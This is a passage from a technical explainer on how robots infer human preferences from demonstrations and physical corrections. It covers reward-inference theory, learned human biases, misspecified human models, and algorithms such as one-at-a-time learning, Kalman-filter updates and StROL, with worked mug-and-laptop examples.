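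If the robot can't rule out any reward function, it also can't act safely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Do modest assumptions suffice?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the fourth step for any programming language in which simple operations have short programs. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the sensible pair. They support the fifth step only with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational and change their own minds about it.

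That is plausible for a whole human life but less so for a single task with a mug. "Avoids the laptop, but the arm slides" is a short description, and it might well belong to the simplest pair. Even then, a preference for simplicity wouldn't pick that pair out, because the absurd pairs can contain it as a subroutine and be only slightly longer, and the reversed pair is about the same length. The argument against relying on simplicity therefore doesn't need the conjecture.

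The usual reply is that nobody has to start from simplicity alone, because a few modest assumptions about people are enough. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree, writing that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusion, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

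In the mug case, a designer could assume that the person isn't trying to do badly, which rules out the anti-rational and reversed pairs. Assuming that what the person does depends on what they want rules out the indifferent pair. If the designer also assumes that the person cares about the laptop, the distance to themselves and the length of the path, but not about particular movements, the robot can rule out the fully rational pair in the table.

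These assumptions are consistent with both a careless person and a sliding arm. To tell which it is, the designer could tape a line to the table, ask the person to guide the arm along it, and count how often the arm slides off. This test assumes that the person is trying to follow the tape, which few people would dispute. So modest assumptions can be enough for one arm and one kind of error, if somebody thinks to test for it.

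Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a decision was made. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker, either to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. She wants the money if she worked out from her cards that she would probably win, and she wants to flatter him if she judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. But an observer would need access to her reasoning and would have to know what each part of it referred to.

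### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a robot can learn the planner instead of having a designer specify it. They simulated 12 demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven cells that carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Others were short-sighted, easily tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The rest added random errors to one of these styles or to optimal play.

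Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to serve as the planner. They assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way in every maze, then tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, so its planning stayed fairly close to rational.

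| Model of the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some true rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, without that start | 2.6% |

The version that did not start from an optimal planner predicted the demonstrators' actions in new mazes better than any other. It got 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions right, compared with 63.6% for the version that did start from one, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this failure, in which a planner and reward together can fit the behaviour very well and still misrepresent what the demonstrator wants.

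*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a small example to show that predicting people's behavior better can make inference about what they want worse. In the mug version, three careless people and six careful people give demonstrations, and we know what each of them wants. Two of the careless people go over the laptop and one passes near its edge. Two of the careful people pass near the edge and four go wide. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly predicts that careful people pass near the edge two-thirds of the time.

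With even priors, the exact model gives 50–50 odds that a person who took a path near the edge is careful. The wrong model gives two-to-one odds, which match the true ratio of careful to careless people who took that path. The probability of correctly identifying what all nine people want is 0.125 with the exact model and 0.148 with the wrong one. (Milli and Dragan print a smaller value for the second, with an extra factor of 2/3, but their claim holds.) The wrong model does better because its error offsets the error in the prior, which is even although the sample has twice as many careful people as careless ones.

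A neural planner also loses some reward because it only approximates good planning. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network that knew some true rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses more reward than learning the biases gains. Their full results are more mixed. The exact planner knew nothing about the demonstrators' biases, yet it scored between 87.5% and 98.9% with biased demonstrators who made no random errors. With random errors, its scores ranged from 8.7% to 92.1%.

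In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use ordinary supervised learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data their method approaches the best possible inference, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method still needs training examples in which the true reward is known, and these are harder to get in a kitchen, where there is usually no record of the reward, than in a simulator, where the designer sets it.

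### How much does a wrong model cost?

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. This person deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do.

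They also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved people. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̃ the ones the robot infers. Then, on average over possible sets of demonstrations,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's real action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. If D halves, so does the bound. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further must never make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition, so a designer can't take it for granted.

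They then tested the relationship on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the robot's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play toward that policy. The error in the inferred landing spot shrank as the model improved, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward. But the robot had to infer only one number. The theory also assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely, which is not true in the mug scene.

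In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data from one environment. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error. The noisily rational model still finds the best behaviour if the person takes the best action more often than any other. In the mug scene, the careful person's arm can slide onto A up to about a third of the time and B will still be their most common path, so a robot that doesn't model the sliding will still rank B first. At 41%, A is the most common path and the robot ranks it first.

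A wrong value of β also does no harm in their analysis, though it matters when the robot has only one or two demonstrations. A single β may be too crude if the person is careful about one feature and careless about another. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, distance from a laptop varied nearly three times as much across people's unguided demonstrations as distance from a person did in a separate task.

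*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, measures how wrong the inferred reward can get. Its scale runs from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, the error can reach 0.5, at which point the two rewards are nearly unrelated. This happens because the bonuses and penalties in potential shaping cancel only at the right discount rate. They can be arbitrarily large, so a tiny mismatch can leave a large remainder. A slightly wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes can cause an equally large error.

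Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, because they can reverse the inferred preference. Someone who slightly dislikes having the mug near the laptop acts almost the same as someone who slightly likes it. Reversing such a weak preference does the person little harm.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling all the weights moves them a long way without changing behaviour, while two sets of tiny weights with opposite signs are close together but produce opposite behaviour. The criticism is fair, but the papers also address different cases. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for people who satisfy their condition, whereas Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards could exclude some of their worst cases. A robot with three features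 for a mug has such a restricted set, if the features are the right ones. The sliding arm would still mislead it, so for household robots a consistent error in steering is probably a more urgent problem than a slightly wrong discount rate.

Mistakes can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of what they want, so their behaviour reveals nothing about what they want. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer where it is. This helps only if the observer knows that the person is overoptimistic.

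### Showing and doing

People also deliberately depart from the most efficient behaviour when they are teaching. In the first of two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people move to one of three goals on a grid, either just to get there or to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer. People who were showing a partner took that route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

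In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were showing the task spent more time on safe coloured tiles than people who were just doing it, and sometimes walked in loops over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the people showing the task, even though it modelled everyone as just doing it.

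In the first mug scene, someone who only wants to protect the laptop slightly prefers B, but B leaves the robot's probability for "avoid the laptop" at 0.25, while C would raise it to 0.69. A good teacher therefore shows C, even though the path is longer.

A robot that knows it is being taught could also reason that a person who wanted to protect the laptop would have shown C. When it sees B, it lowers the probability of "avoid the laptop" to 0.06. This assumes that the teacher never shows A, and picks B or C in proportion to the square of the probability that an ordinary robot would assign to the right explanation after seeing it. If the person wasn't teaching, the robot's conclusion is much too strong. The table gives the average probability that the robot assigns to "avoid the laptop" when that explanation is true.

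| | Person is teaching | Person is just doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Robot assumes doing | 0.64 | 0.44 |

In this scene, assuming that the person is teaching gains less than 0.01 when the assumption is right and loses about 0.08 when it is wrong. Milli and Dragan prove a related result for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. They call a robot literal if it assumes that people just do the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they teach. The four pairings rank as follows from best to worst, though ties are possible: a pedagogic robot with a person who teaches, a literal robot with a person who teaches, a literal robot with a person who just does the task, and a pedagogic robot with a person who just does the task.

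Milli and Dragan then ran both robots on the data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Even with people who had been asked to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. One reason is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the ordinary model fit better for 89.7% of the others. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore also differ from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help either.

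The literal assumption is safer for a robot that can't tell whether it is being taught. A robot that makes this assumption also benefits from good teaching, so Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach instead of making robots read more into demonstrations. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) tested this kind of help with 20 beginners. In simulation, differences in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average, even though all the demonstrations completed the task. Some of the beginners then trained with augmented-reality guidance. After the guidance was removed, the robots they taught succeeded more often than robots taught by untrained people, by 63 points on average at moving blocks and by 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, with no further practice, the advantage was still 24 points at avoiding obstacles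 and 39 points at handling unfamiliar fruit. These scores measure whether the robot completed the task, so they don't show whether training would also help a robot tell a careless person from one whose arm slides.

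## A person pushes the robot arm in the middle of a task

Someone who sees a robot arm make a mistake can correct it immediately, without giving a whole new demonstration. Suppose the arm is bringing a coffee mug down from a cabinet and carries it so high above the table that the mug would break if it slipped. The person pushes the arm down. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues worked out what a robot can learn from such a push. The same four researchers ran a second study in 2018, and the journal paper by Losey and colleagues combines the two.

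### A spring that returns to the old path

Most robots that share a space with people use impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. The motors pull the arm toward its planned path as a damped spring would. At each instant the command to the joints is

u_R = K(q_R − q) + B(q̇_R − q̇),

where q and q̇ are the joints' actual positions and velocities, and q_R and q̇_R are the planned ones. K sets the stiffness of the spring and B the damping. If a person presses the arm down, it gives way, and the resistance grows as the arm gets further from the plan. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back up. Someone who wants the mug kept low therefore has to hold it there until the task is over.

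This makes the arm safe to touch but doesn't change its plan. Other standard reactions, such as stopping or going limp, have the same limitation. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) traces this limitation to the assumption that the robot's reward function is right. Under that assumption, a push can only be a disturbance, and the robot is correct to return to its old path.

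But people rarely push a robot that is doing what they want. The robot's path is the best one under its current weights, so a deliberate push is evidence that the weights are wrong. Bajcsy and colleagues kept the spring for safety but had the robot also revise its weights and replan. This changes the rest of the current attempt, whereas earlier methods that learned from corrections improved the next one.

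### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for acting when part of the state is hidden. The robot can measure its own position and velocity. The hidden part is θ, the person's weights. At each instant the reward is

θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖²,

where φ is the list of features at that instant and u_H is the torque that the person's push puts on the joints. The second term is a penalty for the person's effort, so the robot can't do well by letting the person move it. The push is also an observation of θ. Its probability is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward that would follow if the push were added to the robot's own action and the robot then behaved perfectly. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1, applied to a single push.

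An exact solution would give the best possible response to every push, but nobody can compute it while a person is leaning on the arm. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers couldn't exactly solve a toy problem with four state variables within a second. A seven-jointed arm has 14, plus the weights. They therefore make four approximations:

1. The robot plans as if it will know the true weights at the next instant. This separates learning from moving, but it also means that the robot never moves in a certain way just to find something out.
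2. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible setting.
3. The robot plans one trajectory from start to goal, not an action for every state it might reach, and follows it with impedance control.
4. The robot converts the push into a complete trajectory that the person seems to want, and compares that trajectory with its own plan.

For the fourth step, the robot bends its planned trajectory ξ_R into an intended trajectory ξ_H:

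ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H contains the push at the current instant and zeros at all other instants, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Suppose the path has five waypoints between two fixed ends, and a push moves the third waypoint down by 6 cm. In the journal paper, A links each waypoint to its neighbours, so the second and fourth waypoints go down by 4 cm and the first and fifth by 2 cm. Without these links, only the third waypoint would move, and the path would have a sharp kink. The method handles changes to the path's shape, but Losey and colleagues say that preferences about timing, such as wanting the mug to move more slowly near a person, would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

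The robot now has two trajectories and can apply the noisily rational model to them. Losey and colleagues assume that people choose ξ_H with a probability that rises with its reward and falls with its distance from ξ_R, because bigger changes take more effort. They approximate the sum over all the alternatives near the robot's current path, which leaves

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp( θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² ).

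The prior is a bell curve with variance α, centred on the weights θ₀ that the robot started with. After several pushes, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α,

where the sum runs over the pushes. The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule that the robot can apply after every push:

θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

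The robot raises a feature's weight if the feature is higher on the intended path than on the planned one, and lowers the weight if the feature is lower. The number α works as a learning rate. In the derivation, α is larger when the robot is less sure of its starting weights, so the robot learns more from each push.

The same push always adds the same amount to the weights, and the formula doesn't limit how large they can grow. They stop growing when the person sees that the new path looks right and stops pushing. The person judges the path partly by touch, so Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the task each time, not from the arm's present position. If the plan always began wherever the person had just moved the arm, the spring would never resist, and the person couldn't feel where the robot was trying to go.

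In a simulation with a single unknown weight, Losey and colleagues compared their rule with a slower method that kept a probability for each of two candidate values. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the slower method. The slower method also uses the first approximation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much regret comes from never exploring.

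Researchers also tested a robot that bent its path near each push but did not update its weights, which would have changed the whole plan. It needed more corrections to get around a laptop than the learning robot, which followed the simulated person's preferred path on its own after four corrections.

### Ten people correct a JACO2 arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-jointed Kinova arm. Ten people from the Berkeley community took part. All had technical backgrounds, but none had experience with this robot. In one task the arm tilted a cup that it should have kept upright. In another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning method and twice with plain impedance control.

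The researchers chose the true reward themselves because they could not measure what each participant wanted. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, then told them to get the desired behaviour with as little pushing as possible. The study therefore measures how well people can convey a preference the researchers gave them.

With the learning robot, participants used less force, spent less of the 15-second task pushing, and got the arm closer to the desired path. All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001. Participants also answered a survey with a seven-point scale, on which higher scores are better.

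| Survey topic | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response didn't surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The learning robot was no more predictable than the one using impedance control, which responds to a push like a spring. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. A second attempt helped slightly with impedance control but not with learning, which may mean that people get used to a springlike response more easily.

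The baseline couldn't learn at all, so it was fairly easy to beat. Each task also had only one wrong weight, and the robot already had the right feature for it, so a push could hardly teach the robot the wrong thing.

### When a push changes more than the person meant

When a task involves several features, a push can easily change one that the person wanted to leave alone. Pressing down on a robot hand that holds a cup, for instance, tends to twist the wrist too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprints the abstract of the team's second study, which starts from the observation that real users' corrections don't change only what they intend.

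To see the effect, take a robot with two features, the mug's height above the table and its tilt. Both weights start at 0, α is 0.5, and the weight on path length stays fixed. The person presses the arm down to lower the mug and accidentally tips it. Height falls by 0.6 and tilt rises by 0.2, so the change in features is (−0.6, +0.2). The update rule gives

(0, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.6, +0.2) = (−0.3, +0.1).

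The robot has correctly learned to keep the mug low, but it has also learned a positive weight for tilting. Its next plan may tip the mug on purpose, and the person then has to straighten it. A second push that changes the features by (0, −0.2) brings the weights to (−0.3, 0), which removes the tilt weight the robot learned from the first push.

Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning. In their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, the robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. It finds the feature the person most likely meant to change with the push and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it picks height and gets (−0.3, 0) from the first push.

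To choose which feature's weight to update, the robot would in principle compute J_i, the change in its best path's feature totals if it adjusted only the weight on feature i. A person who wanted to change only that weight would ideally push the features in the direction of J_i, so the robot would pick the feature with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ|, where ΔΦ is the change the push actually made. Computing J_i takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a feature's weight mainly changes that same feature. Under this assumption, the robot updates the weight of the feature that changed most.

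More made-up pushes show several ways this rule can fail. The weights are written as (height, tilt) and start at (0, 0) in every row.

| What the person means to do | Change in features | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the mug | (−0.6, +0.2) | (−0.3, +0.1) | (−0.3, 0) |
| Lower the mug, but the wrist twists a lot | (−0.2, +0.3) | (−0.1, +0.15) | (0, +0.15) |
| Lower the mug and straighten it | (−0.6, −0.5) | (−0.3, −0.25) | (−0.3, 0) |
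| Lower the mug, with tilt measured in units a quarter the size | (−0.6, +0.8) | (−0.3, +0.4) | (0, +0.4) |

If the accidental change is larger than the intended one, one-at-a-time learning uses the accidental change and ignores the intended one. If the person means to change two things at once, the robot learns about only one of them. The person can teach both by pressing down first and then straightening the mug, because the robot chooses which feature to learn about at each moment. The last row describes the same physical push as the first but measures tilt in a different unit. Losey and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by scaling all the features to have the same sensitivity, and a designer who adds a feature later has to scale it too.

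The two rules performed identically when a simulated person made perfect corrections. Losey and colleagues then simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 moments on average and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56.

### Twelve people compare the two rules

The second user study tested the two rules on the same kind of arm with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot had three features: the length of the path, the distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task only the table weight was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

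| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights' match with the true ones | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the final learned path | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
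| Regret of the arm's actual motion | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

One-at-a-time learning protected the cup angle in both tasks, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately with this method (p < 0.001). The second row of the made-up pushes suggests a reason. Whenever a push changes the cup's angle more than its height, the robot ignores the change in height, even if height is all the person wants to change.

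Participants thought that the one-at-a-time robot updated its weights more correctly (p = 0.031) and that they had to undo its mistakes less often (p < 0.01). They didn't feel significantly more successful with it, and undoing a mistake was no easier. The rule also didn't measurably reduce effort, and the arm's motion during the task was about equally good with or without it. The benefit was in the robot's final weights, so the rule would matter most if the robot kept using those weights for later tasks, which neither study tested.

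### Keeping track of what is still uncertain

Both rules keep only a best estimate of the weights. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes how this can mislead a robot. A person pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both, though the person may want it to carry the coffee over the table. With only a best estimate, the robot can't tell that it has good evidence about the laptop and almost none about the table.

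Their remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. It replaces the single learning rate α with a matrix K, which the robot recalculates after each correction:

θ_new = θ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

K depends on how uncertain the robot is about each weight, how noisy people's corrections are, and how much the best path would change if the weights changed. If the features don't affect each other and preferences stay constant, each weight has its own learning rate. With suitable units, this rate is the weight's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance.

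Suppose the robot is sure that tilting is bad but has no information about height. Its weights are (0, −0.5), with variances of 1 for height and 0.05 for tilt, and the noise has a variance of 0.2. The learning rates are then 1/1.2 = 0.83 for height and 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for tilt. The push that changed the features by (−0.6, +0.2) moves the weights to (−0.50, −0.46), so the robot learns a lot about height and the accidental tilt has little effect. The variance for height falls to 0.17. A robot equally unsure about both features would have the same learning rate for both, and the filter would protect it from accidental changes no better than all-at-once learning does.

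While a person is still teaching, the robot can also use the variances to pick a starting position or virtual scene in which a correction would reduce its uncertainty most. It can calculate the reduction in advance, because in a Kalman filter the new uncertainty doesn't depend on what the correction turns out to be. A scene with the laptop far from the arm's path wouldn't help the robot learn about the laptop, because no small correction there would change the laptop feature.

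After the person stops teaching, the robot can also plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the reward weights, along with weights one standard deviation away in each direction, and looks for a path whose worst reward under any of them is as high as possible. That search is hard for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley instead find the best path for each set of weights and follow the path for the set whose best reward is lowest. This is faster, but it plans for one pessimistic case and may miss a compromise that is acceptable under every set.

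The filter was tested only in simulation, with 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the arm's starting position. The simulated person was biased and corrected only the waypoint that was furthest off, which broke the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than a rule with one learning rate for all the weights. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of the laptop weight but not of the table weight.

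### Pushes that make sense only together

So far, the robot has treated each push as separate evidence. The same assumption caused trouble with repeated demonstrations of one path, and it can cause more trouble with pushes, because people sometimes have to make one thing worse to fix another.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag between them. The arms are heading for the wrong side of the table, and the person can push only one at a time. Pushing the first arm toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores the bag's shape.

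Suppose each push moves the bag 1 unit closer to the right place, and the first push raises the bag's distortion by 0.4 while the second lowers it by 0.4. With α = 0.5, all-at-once learning raises the weight on distortion from 0 to +0.2 and then returns it to 0. One-at-a-time learning never changes that weight, because each push changes the bag's position more than its shape. Both robots end up giving no weight to whether the bag is crushed, although the person took care to protect it.

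Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate θ, the robot adds up the reward of the trajectory after each push, counting older ones less, and subtracts the effort. Call the result D(θ). The likelihood is then

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(D*(θ)),

where D*(θ) is the highest score that anyone with the weights θ could have reached with the same number of pushes. A temporary squeeze doesn't count much against "protect the bag", because even the best sequence for that goal includes one. Weights that would make some of the pushes pointless become less likely, since a person with those weights could have saved the effort. Finding D* is slow, so the robot does it beforehand for a limited set of candidate weights. During the task it calculates only D.

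Nine people corrected the two real arms in five episodes each. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates.

| How the robot reads the pushes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As one sequence | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final trajectory, after all the pushes | 53% |

Reading the pushes separately was no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The final trajectory was also a poor guide, because people couldn't correct both the destination and the bag's shape along the whole path. In a simpler online task with one simulated robot, part of an experiment with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence of corrections. The advantage of using the sequence therefore depends on people being unable to correct everything at once. It may also shrink if nobody can list the plausible weights beforehand.

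### A learning rule that tolerates bad pushes

People also push too hard. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who overcorrects an arm near a pitcher. The robot's estimate of what the person wants swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and may never settle. One-at-a-time learning doesn't prevent this, because it limits which weights change but not how much they change.

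Mehta and colleagues treat the estimate as a moving point that should end up at the person's true weights θ*. Let e = θ* − θ be the current error and g the direction in which the learning rule moves the weights. A push brings the estimate closer to the truth exactly when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0.

In the mug example, suppose the true weights are (−0.5, 0). The original push has g = (−0.6, +0.2), and the left side is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so the push helps despite the accidental tilt. A push four times as large has g = (−2.4, +0.8), and the left side is 1.60 − 1.20 = +0.40. The weights become (−1.2, +0.4), which is further from the true weights than they were before the push. One-at-a-time learning would set them to (−1.2, 0), which is also further away than where they started.

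The basin of attraction is the set of pushes that satisfy the inequality. StROL enlarges this set by adding a correction ĝ to g. For the oversized push, a correction of (+1.4, −0.8) would bring the weights exactly to (−0.5, 0). A neural network produces the correction. To train it beforehand, a designer specifies which weights people are likely to have and how their pushes deviate from ideal ones. A computer then simulates many such people and adjusts the network to make the left side of the inequality as negative as possible.

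The network can therefore help only by steering the robot toward preferences that the designer expected. If the network's correction were too strong, the robot would interpret every push as one of those preferences and nobody could teach it anything else, so Mehta and colleagues limit the correction to the size of g.

In a test of StROL, 12 people pushed a seven-jointed Franka Emika Panda arm to correct its path as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. The designer had included the preferences for two of the three tasks but not the third. The baselines were one-at-a-time learning and a method that ignores pushes unrelated to any known feature. With StROL, people spent significantly less time correcting the arm and found it more intuitive to teach, and the learned paths had significantly less regret. With the baselines, some people gave up after a few corrections, and others kept pushing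 for a long time without much effect. The reported averages combine all three tasks, so they don't show how StROL does specifically when the person wants something unexpected.

In tests with 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm, StROL had the lowest regret even when their pushes were noisier than in training. It only tied with the baselines when people's preferences came from a different distribution than the designer had assumed. In a driving simulation, it lost most of its advantage when people behaved much more erratically than expected. It did not clearly do worse than the baselines in either case.

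### One learner for demonstrations, pushes and comparisons

All these methods start with a list of features, but *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, does not use one. Its neural network assigns a reward directly to each state and is trained on the assumption that what a person does is better than the nearby alternatives.

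For a demonstration, the robot bends the path at random, much as a push would, and trains the network to give the demonstrated path a higher reward than the bent ones. For a push, the corrected stretch of the path should score higher than both the robot's original stretch and random variations of the correction. For a comparison, the motion that the person prefers should score higher than the other. The robot treats each of these as a choice between two options under the noisily rational model. It trains three such networks on the same data and averages their rewards. A trajectory optimiser then finds a path, so the robot doesn't have to practise by trial and error next to a person.

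Fifteen people taught a real arm with this method and three others that also need no features. Five of them taught it to carry a cup near the table, five to keep away from the user, and five to scoop and pour. Everyone gave each method six pieces of feedback. The unified method had significantly lower regret than all three baselines in keeping away from the user. In the other two tasks, it beat two of the baselines but not behaviour cloning. Participants rated it the best learner, though they didn't significantly prefer using it to behaviour cloning. The two methods that people liked less also took over 15 minutes to train and run instead of about 10, which may have affected the ratings.

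Giving up features is a disadvantage when the features are right. In simulated teaching with 20 demonstrations and corrections, Mehta and Losey compared their method with the all-at-once rule and with a method that can learn missing features from extra demonstrations.

| What the robot knows beforehand | How the unified method compares |
|---|---|
| All the features | Ties with both on table height, loses to one on avoiding the laptop, loses to both on keeping a cup upright |
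| All but one | Beats one on table height, beats both on the laptop and the cup |
| None | Beats both on all three tasks |

A robot learns more from each push when it has a short, correct list of features, because it has only a few weights to adjust. If the list lacks the feature the person cares about, the robot attributes the push to a feature on the list. In a separate simulation with one feature missing, a robot that learned from comparisons got worse as people gave it more of them.

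Replacing the features with a network doesn't remove the assumption that people's corrections are usually improvements. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. The network would learn to prefer stopping there. The same person could watch two complete motions and choose the better one, so a robot that receives both kinds of feedback might detect the bias. Mehta and Losey haven't built that yet. Their method also can't guarantee that a learned path is safe for people nearby unless the designer limits the arm's speed or workspace.

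## A correction about something the robot does not represent

Suppose the arm is carrying the mug across the table again, but its designer gave it only two features, the mug's height and its tilt. The planned path goes over the laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and the robot's hand drops a little as the joints turn. Height falls by 0.4 and tilt rises by 0.1. The mug is also much further from the laptop, but the robot has no feature that measures this.

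Both weights start at 0 and α is 0.5, so the all-at-once rule from the last section gives

(0, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.4, +0.1) = (−0.2, +0.05).

One-at-a-time learning gives (−0.2, 0). With either rule, the robot infers that the person wants the mug low. Nothing in its reward favours going round the laptop, so its next plan again takes the mug over the keyboard, but lower. A second push like the first brings the height weight to −0.4. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because a Kalman filter's variance for the height weight shrinks with each push, whatever the person's reason for pushing.

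*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with a similar mistake. A woman pushes a robot's arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for the table but none for people, so it learns to stay closer to the table. Even a robot that keeps a probability for every setting of the weights only works out which setting is most likely to be right, and doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

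### Noticing that no explanation fits

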